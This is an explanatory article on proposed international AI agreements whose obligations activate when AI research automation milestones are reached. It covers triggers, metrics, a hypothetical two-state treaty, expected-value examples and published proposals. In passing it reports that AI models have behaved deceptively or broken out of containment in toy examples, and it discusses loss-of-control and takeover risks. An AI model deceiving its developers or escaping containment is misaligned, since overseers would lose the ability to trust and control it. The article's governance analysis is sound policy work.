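# International agreements that take effect when AI research automation milestones are reached

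## What a triggered AI agreement is

A triggered agreement is an international agreement whose main obligations apply only after the parties find that a defined event has occurred. In the artificial intelligence (AI) agreements covered here, that event is a milestone in AI research automation, meaning a stated point at which AI systems do a given amount of the AI research and development (R&D) that people did before. States would sign early, change little at first, and take on burdensome duties once the milestone is reached. These might include notifying each other, testing systems jointly or slowing development together. No such agreement was known to exist in early December 2026. The closest arrangement was a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced that September.

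Triggered agreements have a precedent in company safety policy. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, published a primer on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a named measure if a named capability appears. In its worked example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that users cannot get that help from it and that terrorists cannot steal its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can run). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published similar policies. Part of the attraction was political. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same text, because the sceptic expects to do little more than testing.

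Unlike a company, which can test its own model and decide alone what the result means, rival states have to agree on who measures progress towards a milestone, who decides whether it has been reached, and what happens when one of them disputes the finding.

### The parts of the agreement

The trigger is the event or measured value that switches the obligations on, together with the rule for deciding that it has happened. Choosing the value is hard. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied when states should relax a limit on AI and found that a condition that tracks the real danger closely tends to be hard to verify. The same trade-off applies to triggers. He also expects developers to work towards whatever condition the text contains, regardless of its intent. With a trigger, they would be tempted to stay just below it.

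Detection means finding out where the measured value stands. Private companies hold most of the evidence, since they use their newest systems internally before selling them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that these companies' disclosures of how much research they have automated are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. Tests can also miss a capability that better prompting or tools would reveal. The Carnegie primer addressed uncertain tests with a buffer, so that the commitment applies when tests suggest the capability is near. States would probably want a wider buffer than a company does, because notification and joint testing also take time.

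The decision rule then determines who or what turns the evidence into a finding. The agreement could take effect automatically when a number reaches a set level, a joint commission could decide by consensus, or an outside panel could decide by majority. Consensus gives each party a veto just when the duties are about to become burdensome. An outside panel removes the veto, but Finke warns that states may see an expert council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join.

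The finding activates dormant obligations, which are duties a state has accepted but need not perform until the trigger fires. The most demanding is a coordinated slowdown, in which several states or developers together reduce the pace of frontier AI development. Laboratories could keep working during a slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that developers move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work and the spread of existing AI.

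Some duties must apply from the day the agreement is signed, or it can never be triggered. Developers must report the measured value, and the parties need people and equipment to check the reports. These duties are a light burden compared with a slowdown, but they are the only part of the agreement that anyone can observe working before the milestone is reached.

Exit covers how a party leaves and how the whole arrangement ends. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets out criteria for voiding the entire treaty; they mostly regulate how a state can leave if its interests change. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces, allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Triggered agreements are particularly weak here because a party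 that sees the milestone coming can give notice and leave before its duties take effect, unless the milestone is reached before the notice period ends.

General treaty law would give less help to a state that tries to leave late. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if, among other things, the parties did not foresee the change. A state would struggle to argue that the parties did not foresee a milestone named in the treaty.

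### Four devices it resembles

A triggered agreement is in force from the start, and only its heavier duties wait for the milestone. A condition for entry into force also delays obligations, but until it is met the treaty is not in force for anyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, has never entered into force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Negotiators could make an AI milestone a condition of this sort, but they would then have no treaty body to collect data during the wait and no agreed way to declare that the milestone had been reached, unless they set up an interim organisation as the test-ban states did.

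An escape clause differs from a trigger because it ends duties instead of starting them. The Carnegie primer suggests one for companies, which could stop adhering to their commitments if an actor outside those commitments came close to building more capable models. Limits that apply immediately and lift later belong in the same category as escape clauses. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The difference matters most when the parties cannot agree whether a milestone has been reached, because Pachocki's limits would then remain in force, while a triggered slowdown would not begin.

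Framework treaties leave specific duties to be agreed later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a two-step process in which states first accept loosely specified obligations and then fill them in through protocols. The ozone treaty of 1985 began this way. Finke notes that its parties were not certain enough to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research. Every later protocol needs a new negotiation and fresh consent. Signatories of a triggered agreement instead consent to the specific duties at the outset, which is very useful if the second negotiation would otherwise take place while AI research is accelerating rapidly.

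"We will slow down if you do" is a promise conditional on the other side's conduct. It can apply today, however advanced AI is, and it lapses when the other side stops slowing down. A trigger depends on a fact about AI, so a rival's behaviour does not activate it. A workable treaty would probably contain both conditions, since a state is unlikely to keep slowing down after it catches the other racing. The parties would then need measurements of AI systems and how developers use them to tell whether the milestone has been reached, as well as verification, the means by which one party checks that another is doing what it promised.

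### AI research automation and the reason for singling it out

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. AI research automation means AI systems taking over work in any of these stages. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing everything. Pistillo and colleagues instead divide the work into execution, review and decision-making. On their evidence, developers have handed over most of the execution and a growing part of the review, while people still set the higher-level direction and approve consequential steps such as releasing a model. A milestone has to specify which work it covers, because a company whose AI writes nearly all its code may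 still have people choosing its research questions.

Governments worry that people could misuse AI skills in biology or hacking. Research automation raises a further worry because it could change how fast all the other skills arrive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. New software can go back into the process almost immediately, whereas new chips have to be made in factories. The result could be an "intelligence explosion", in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. States would then have less time to agree on slowing or forgoing a capability. Since progress might outpace ordinary policymaking,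 the paper recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on diminishing returns, which researchers summarise in a number *r*, roughly how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple model, software quality is proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is cumulative research effort. After full automation, software does the research, so *R* grows at a speed proportional to *R*^*r*, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to *R*^(*r*−1). As *R* rises, that percentage rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and rises if *r* is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged,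 progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Other bottlenecks could well emerge, since experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more. The same group concedes that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow. IFP adds that full automation might only sustain the current trend. Chan, Padarath and colleagues doubt that high scores on coding tests translate directly into productivity at work.

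Measurements of the actual pace conflict. According to IFP, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research institute, showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own tests showed its latest models improving faster than before. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. One would expect gains on such tasks first, so this is some evidence of acceleration but weak evidence about research as a whole. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two.

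In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement acknowledging that nobody can easily predict how much automation will accelerate progress. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, the term used in 2026 for deliberately managing the speed of automated AI development, but they did not name a trigger.

### What a trigger could measure

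An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an eight-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Time horizons measure what a system can do in tests, whether or not a developer uses it for research.

The share of research led by AI measures how much researchers use AI. Raters place pieces of work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Anthropic's definition, under which an AI "leads" when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out that the person can approve the work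 without understanding it.

The speed-up of progress is the current pace divided by the pace in an agreed earlier period. It comes closest to measuring what people fear, but it shows an acceleration only after it has begun, and the parties can dispute the baseline.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to bring more capability, and chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count them. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for international agreements whose lowest thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Compute is also not direct evidence of whether people or AI systems are doing the research.

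Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their own automation, but Bodkin and colleagues report that neither has proposed a threshold at which limits would begin. Bodkin and colleagues also cite one of 25 surveyed researchers, who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less relevant it is to the intelligence explosion it is meant to detect. This is a drawback of any trigger. States need a specific threshold to activate a treaty, and any threshold they pick will sometimes activate it when there is little danger or fail to activate it when the danger is serious. Using several metrics would help somewhat because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe, they can make up for each other's weaknesses.

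### An invented agreement between two states

The following agreement and its parties are invented. State A has the most advanced AI developers, and State B is eight months behind. That gap is close to estimates of the real American lead over China, which are about eight months (IFP), around seven (Finke), and six to seven (ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). If capabilities double every four months, the rate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, State B is two doublings behind, so when A's best system can handle forty-hour tasks, B's can handle ten-hour tasks.

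The milestone, chosen only for illustration, is that AI leads half of the research work at any one developer in either state. Until then both states collect monthly figures from their developers and share them with a joint commission, on which each has equal votes. Once the commission finds that a developer has met the milestone, three things follow:

1. Within seven days, A and B notify each other of the systems that their developers are using for research.
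2. Within six weeks of the finding, their experts evaluate the most capable of those systems together.
3. Both states then slow frontier development to a pace fixed in the agreement, until the commission agrees to lift the limit.

Either state may withdraw on four months' notice, the period that Finke recommends for a limit on training compute.

A's developers will most likely reach the milestone first. B would then have to slow down while its own developers are still months from reaching it, and A would have to slow down while its rival is eight months behind. A state that gave notice on the day of the finding would remain bound through the joint evaluation and for about eleven weeks of the slowdown.

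## The case for agreeing now and acting later

States A and B could instead wait and negotiate a slowdown once AI systems are doing much more of the research. Supporters of triggered agreements think waiting would be a mistake, mainly because the two sides would then have to negotiate in a hurry. They also think states can sign today without first agreeing on how soon the danger will come.

### Why sign before the milestone

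People who follow AI disagree widely about when it will reach human level. A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post called for a conditional treaty between the United States and China. It reported that some technology executives and academics expected human-level AI in as little as two or three years, while sceptics thought it could take a decade. If governments have to settle this disagreement before they sign an agreement, they probably won't sign one.

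In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with requirements that relax if progress slows. Three of the coauthors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea had some support among scientists in China as well as in the West. The paper was mostly about regulation in general, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, turned the idea into an outline for a treaty in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024).

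The Observatory argued that its treaty would not restrict any existing AI or future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling. That matters for winning over people like Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". They give up very little by signing if the milestone is as remote as they think.

A milestone in AI research automation may be close. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research led by AI rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Less than one more doubling would bring it to one half, the milestone in the invented agreement. With a milestone that low, a state that signed today expecting the agreement never to take effect would be taking a real risk.

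These figures also support starting talks early. Negotiators who began when the share was 1 per cent would have had about half a year before it reached 26 per cent, which is very little time to write rules for a major industry. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They also think a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive military one, and that rivals might act pre-emptively to prevent this. Two governments drafting their first inspection rules in those conditions would each suspect the other of playing for time. If they had signed the rules beforehand, they would still have to decide whether the milestone had been reached, but not how to respond. States may also accept common rules more readily while none is sure who will be ahead, although this is disputed.

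A fixed commitment also helps people prepare. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, points out that a company can plan backwards from one. If it expects the dangerous capability in three years, it knows its safeguards have to work by then. Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own security and safety standard in time. A government could likewise plan ahead by recruiting inspectors and passing the laws it would need to order a slowdown.

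### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each party loses 20 from a slowdown but avoids a loss of 50 if the milestone arrives. If the milestone never arrives, there is no loss of 50 to avoid. A sceptic puts the chance of arrival at 5 per cent, and a worried party puts it at 60 per cent.

Let *p* be a party's estimate of the probability that the milestone will be reached. A party loses 20 from an immediate slowdown whether or not the milestone is reached, so the expected value is 50*p* − 20. It loses 20 from a triggered slowdown only if the milestone is reached, so the expected value is *p* × (50 − 20), or 30*p*.

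| Party | Chance of milestone | Immediate slowdown | Triggered slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | −17.5 | +1.5 |
| Worried party | 60% | +10 | +18 |

The sceptic would refuse an immediate slowdown but accept one triggered by the milestone. The worried party would accept either but does better with the trigger, because it avoids a loss of 20 in the 40 per cent of cases in which the milestone never arrives. If *p* is the probability a party gives to the milestone arriving, the trigger adds 20 × (1 − *p*), which is 19 for the sceptic and 8 for the worried party. This gain falls to zero as a party becomes certain that the milestone will arrive.

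The formula also shows that the parties don't need to agree on when the milestone will arrive. If the averted loss exceeds the cost, any party that gives the milestone some chance of arriving gains from the triggered agreement, and the probability it assigns affects only how much it gains.

### What the example assumes

Both parties in the example believe that the milestone would bring a loss of 50. A government might instead expect full automation soon but think, as IFP suggests is possible, that it will only sustain the current pace of progress. It might then put the averted loss well below 20, in which case it would refuse a triggered slowdown however likely it thought the milestone was. A trigger helps parties who disagree about when the danger will come, but not parties who disagree about whether there is a danger.

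The example also assumes that a slowdown starting at the milestone would be as effective as one starting today. Late detection or a party that secretly carried on would reduce the loss averted. If that loss falls to 20, the agreement is worth nothing to either party, and below 20 a slowdown does more harm than good. At 15, for instance, the agreement is worth −0.25 to the sceptic and −3 to the worried party, because each would give up 20 to avert a loss of 15. When the Observatory's proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". People who think that any trigger comes too late are in effect claiming that the averted loss would be below 20.

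If the averted loss is between 20 and about 37, a triggered agreement still benefits both parties, but the worried party would rather slow down immediately. At 30, for example, the triggered agreement is worth 6 to the worried party, and an immediate slowdown is worth 10. The worried party should probably still sign if the sceptic will never accept an immediate slowdown, because the realistic alternative is no agreement. If the sceptic might change its mind within a year, holding out for an immediate slowdown could be better.

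By the time the milestone is reached, AI will probably be worth more to a country's economy and armed forces, so the country will also lose more by pausing work on it. If that loss is 35, the triggered agreement is worth only 0.75 to the sceptic and 9 to the worried party, which would then slightly prefer to slow down now, while the loss is smaller.

False alarms matter much more to the sceptic than to the worried party. If the trigger fires by mistake in a fraction *f* of the cases in which the milestone never arrives, the sceptic, which gives those cases a 95 per cent chance, expects to lose 0.95 × 20 × *f*, or 19*f*. A false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent is enough to cancel its gain of 1.5. The worried party expects to lose only 8*f* and comes out ahead at any rate of false alarms. A sceptical state would therefore have good reason to demand strong evidence before the duties begin, but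 waiting for it makes late detection more likely.

### Karnofsky's if-then reasoning

In the example, the loss of 50 and the cost of 20 are given. For real AI systems, someone has to work out which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify an expensive response. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) is an early attempt. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

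Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a "tripwire" and the safeguards the commitment then requires "mitigations." If the safeguards are not ready in time, the developer must delay releasing the model or stop developing it further. A developer avoids this if its models never reach the tripwire, or if its safeguards are working by the time they do.

Karnofsky wants each tripwire to rest on a plausible account of how the harm would happen. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose while they wait for the technology. This is the same condition as the 50 exceeding the 20. He admits that estimates of the damage will always involve a lot of judgement.

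He also limits tripwires to risks that are hard to deal with. If quick and easy measures would remove a risk, developers can adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without an if-then commitment. By the same reasoning, deferring a treaty duty makes sense only if the duty is burdensome.

One of his six candidate tripwires concerns AI research itself. It has two versions:

- AI can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost.
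- AI causes, by any mechanism, a dramatic acceleration in progress compared with 2022–2024.

Both are much more demanding than a milestone of one half. The suggested preparations include security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, and a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Karnofsky also thinks a framework for international coordination could be important, because a lead in AI research might reinforce itself and the resulting race could end in violent conflict. He calls these risks "speculative and highly debatable", and presents the list as a starting point for better analysis.

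Testing for this tripwire would be slow. Karnofsky suggests designing "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could practically run. If a model does well on one, no practical test could show that it is below the tripwire, so developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. Tests that use realistic research projects may take months and a lot of computing power. States that wanted to rely on them would have to start well before they expected a positive result, especially if AI was improving quickly.

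### From a company's promise to a state's

A company's if-then commitment covers its own models, so a company that reliably stops one of them from helping people build weapons reduces the danger from that model whatever its competitors do. A slowdown is much less valuable if only one state carries it out. If State A stops and State B continues, highly automated AI research still arrives several months later, in B, and A has given up its lead. So each state's promise is worth making mainly because the other makes it too, and each has to expect the other to keep it when the milestone is reached.

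Governments would also be making promises about companies they do not run. A government may need new legislation before it can order a company to delay a model, a step the company's directors could take on their own authority. But a government can bind every developer in its territory. This addresses a weakness Karnofsky acknowledges in the company version, since he does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thinks the framework will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

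By agreeing now, states would lose some freedom to experiment. In 2024 Karnofsky described if-then commitments as prototypes and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, but treaty partners have to agree on every change. It might be sensible to fix the duties in the treaty and let a technical body update the tests, although a state that wants to avoid the duties could then fight over the tests instead.

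Companies have at least sometimes been willing to report inconvenient findings about their own models, which gives some reason for optimism that an agreement's trigger would work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. This is weak evidence about governments, however, because company policies typically call for tighter security, monitoring and controls on use, which are probably far less burdensome than a national slowdown.

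### Whether deferral is an excuse for doing nothing

A government could sign a triggered agreement, announce that it had dealt with the problem and then do nothing for years. A sceptical state might accept severe duties because it never expects to perform them. Signing could also reduce the pressure on politicians to pass domestic rules.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives some support to this worry. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, that developers would pause if AI behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of these things, or come close, and the industry as a whole has not paused. Although nobody had signed such a commitment, the example suggests that a milestone that sounds alarming years in advance can seem unremarkable when it arrives. Writing down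 the threshold and the decision rule in advance would help, but it would not make governments take seriously a finding that the milestone had been reached.

Supporters reply that states can do useful work while the main obligations are dormant. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on automation, preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and developing tools to verify future agreements. Bengio and colleagues say that governments must be able to halt development in response to worrying capabilities and should build this capacity now. Even people who want much stricter measures support similar preparation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every path it considers except one that leads to a halt, but its immediate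 recommendations include building the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and preparing for international agreements.

The worked example shows what such duties could be worth. Suppose that without verification, cheating would reduce the averted loss to 15, so neither party would sign. Suppose also that verification restores the averted loss to 50 and costs each party 1, whether or not the milestone arrives. The agreement is then worth 0.5 to the sceptic and 17 to the worried party, so both would sign.

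The sceptic, however, would refuse any agreement whose standing duties cost it more than 1.5, while the worried party would accept a cost of up to 18. If the duties cost 3 each, the sceptic would lose 1.5 by signing and the worried party would gain 15. If the worried party also paid the sceptic 2, both would gain, the sceptic by 0.5 and the worried party by 13. In practice, the more worried state might pay for most of a joint inspection body or supply the monitoring equipment.

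Governments could neglect these duties too, but their partners would find out sooner. The treaty could require the first reports within six months and a trial inspection within a year. If a state missed those deadlines while the work was still easy, the others would have good reason to doubt that it would slow down later.

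## Published proposals for triggered agreements

Between 2023 and 2026, several authors proposed agreements whose heaviest duties would take effect only after a trigger. These proposals are mostly short and appeared as a magazine article, a forum post, the last few pages of a literature review, and a scenario set partly in the 2030s. They are less detailed than proposals for limits that would start immediately, such as Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The trigger is usually the vaguest part.

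### Coordinated pausing among developers

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", an early scheme for companies instead of states, in which evaluation results determine whether a developer may keep working on a model or release it. Developers would pause together, so that the one that found a dangerous capability would not have to stop while its competitors carried on. A review by Scholefield and colleagues discusses the scheme and lists capabilities that such evaluations might look for, including AI development, hacking, deception and acquiring weapons. Automated AI research is therefore one of many capabilities that could trigger a pause.

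Evaluations make awkward triggers because a high score may not show that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. For AI research, the equivalent might be a trial comparing how much research teams achieve with and without the newest models. That would be better evidence than a coding benchmark, but it could take months, and developers would presumably continue developing models in the meantime.

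### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, set out the organisation's Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME on 15 November 2024. Signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control, the point at which no human could stop a system from pursuing harmful goals.

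Barten wanted the rules ready early because AI can advance suddenly. The transformer, a design from 2017, helped launch modern language models, and he thought another breakthrough of that size might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. He also doubted that alignment research, which tries to make AI act on human values, could replace a treaty, because one developer building a friendly system would not necessarily stop another from building a dangerous one.

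Under Barten's proposed treaty, AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when a pause is needed. Barten chose them because they know how to evaluate models and are independent of the companies that build them, but he did not specify what they should look for. When he posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader complained that it promised a solution but left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause".

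The article also says little about verification. It argues that once the most powerful countries have signed, they will want to check each other's compliance. They probably would, but a rival may still refuse to let them inspect its data centres.

### The ceiling of 0.002 per cent a year

Barten's treaty would let developers build more general systems if they could show a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent (one in 50,000) a year. He describes this as the safety threshold that people accept for nuclear reactors.

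The limit applies to each model separately, so the total risk grows with the number of models. If fifty models were at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent over a decade.

The comparison with reactors is weak. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal for core damage as an example of a quantified safety level. That goal is a chance of less than 0.01 per cent a year, a limit five times Barten's figure. Core damage can also leave people outside the plant unharmed, whereas Barten is worried about extinction. If loss of control killed all eight billion people on Earth, a 0.002 per cent risk would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year from one model.

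It is also very hard to show that a model meets the ceiling. If systems of one type run for a total of *n* years without a failure, a regulator relying on that record alone can be 95 per cent confident that the annual failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Bringing that bound down to 0.002 per cent takes 150,000 failure-free years. A developer could accumulate those years quickly by running many copies, but the copies might all share a fault that appears only in circumstances none of them has met. Reactor engineers can estimate rare accidents by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI system.

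That leaves the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Marie Davidsen Buhl and others that safety cases may at first use evaluations to show that a model lacks a certain capability. But the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A strict institute would therefore reject every application, which would turn the ceiling into a ban. A lenient one would accept an informal estimate, and two institutes' estimates could easily differ a hundredfold.

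### What the 2025 paper changed

The March 2025 paper by Scholefield, Martin and Barten keeps the safety case as an option but sets no numerical ceiling. It first reviews other proposals, most of which set requirements for individual models based on their training compute. Some have several levels. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead use levels of risk, and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

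The paper's own recommendations follow the same model-by-model approach. The 2024 article would have left existing AI alone until the institutes raised the alarm. The 2025 version has a compute threshold, and every model above it must undergo audits during development:

- Safety institutes or other public bodies evaluate the model, with at least partial access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private firms can check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
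- Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute they use.

Only the pause is inactive until triggered. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the state where it is being developed must make sure that development stops.

A pause on one model is much easier for states to accept than a halt to all potentially unsafe training, because a finding against a competitor's model does not stop their own work. But it is poorly suited to research automation, where the danger comes from the overall pace of progress. If a developer in State A had to pause its best research model, its older models could still automate much of its research and State B's developers would continue as before, so the overall pace might hardly change.

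The paper is also unclear about what happens when the institutes cannot determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues seem to want both. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the pause requires a finding that the model does pose one. A model whose risk is uncertain would therefore fail the first standard without triggering the pause. Given how immature evaluations are, that could be the most common result.

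It is also unclear whose institute would make the finding. The most intrusive tests require testers with security clearances, so institutes may only be able to run them on models from their own country and would have to recognise each other's results. In the invented agreement, State A's institute would clear State A's models, and State B would have to trust it. Public institutes are independent of AI companies, but they answer to governments, which have their own reasons for wanting a model cleared during a race. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Inspections would help count chips and data centres but would not settle a disagreement over how risky a model is.

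China's place in the system was also uncertain. According to the paper, China had no official national safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

The authors let the institutes set the compute threshold and add other measures to it. Their recommendations do not say how a paused developer gets permission to resume. Ideally, they say, the treaty should cover military as well as civilian models, which would make it far more useful but also far harder to negotiate. They also recognise that governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents in the hope of building support for a treaty. Relying on incidents to build support is odd for a conditional treaty, whose purpose is to have rules in place before the harm occurs.

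### The version for the United States and China

In 2025, after Washington and Beijing temporarily lowered their tariffs on each other, an article in the South China Morning Post called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign a conditional treaty, arguing that other countries would follow. The treaty would restrict development when models came too close to being able to cause global threats, such as loss of control. A global network of safety institutes would decide whether a model was safe. The article said that China must join the existing network, which excluded it.

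This version also offers China an immediate benefit. The two countries would use controls on computing power to make developers cooperate with the institutes, with both countries on equal terms instead of China facing unilateral US hardware restrictions. Better access to chips could make inspections worth accepting for China even if the trigger conditions are never met.

The United States would have the opposite problem. Triggered agreements are attractive partly because countries give up little when they sign, but here the leading country would give up an advantage on the first day. If the restrictions are part of the reason Chinese developers are behind, lifting them would also narrow the gap before the milestone. American negotiators might offer to relax the restrictions in stages as China passed inspections, which would at least give them something in return.

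### The intelligence explosion convention

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposed an "intelligence explosion convention" in *Idea*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Negotiations would start when AI begins to speed up technological development enormously. He means a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which might take only months or a few years.

Governments would first define a threshold for the start of this period. Benchmarks would serve as guidelines, and could cover AI capabilities, investment in AI and the wider economy. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before any one country is powerful enough to ignore the others. Rivals could still pressure the leader by threatening to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or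 even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But he also wants it late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be very near, and for delegates to have good AI assistance in their deliberations.

There may be no moment when AI can give delegates excellent advice on a dozen treaties but isn't yet doing most AI research. The indicators could also conflict, as Anthropic's automation figures and Epoch AI's benchmarking did in August 2026, when a panel could have defended either decision.

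The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once the threshold was crossed, and to host the convention during that month. Another country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing weights. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", so other countries' delegates would not have much power. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, where membership was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers and the United States wrote almost the whole charter.

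The delegates would draft a series of treaties. MacAskill's agenda includes:

- limits on further AI development, possibly through limits on energy use, and the amount to invest in safety
- who may have superintelligent systems, and what safeguards those systems need before release
- new weapons of mass destruction and advanced tools for persuasion or surveillance
- newly valuable resources on Earth and in space, such as solar power and the deuterium in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors
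- protecting democracy, and people's economic power, once machines can replace workers, soldiers and police
- what rights, if any, digital beings should have

One month is very little time for all this. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took about two months and started from an existing draft. MacAskill expects much of the work to happen in advance, because a planned convention would give think tanks and others a reason to prepare. He also expects that delegates could extend the month if needed. Even so, the hardest bargaining would take place after the threshold is crossed, which is when supporters of triggered agreements most want to avoid it.

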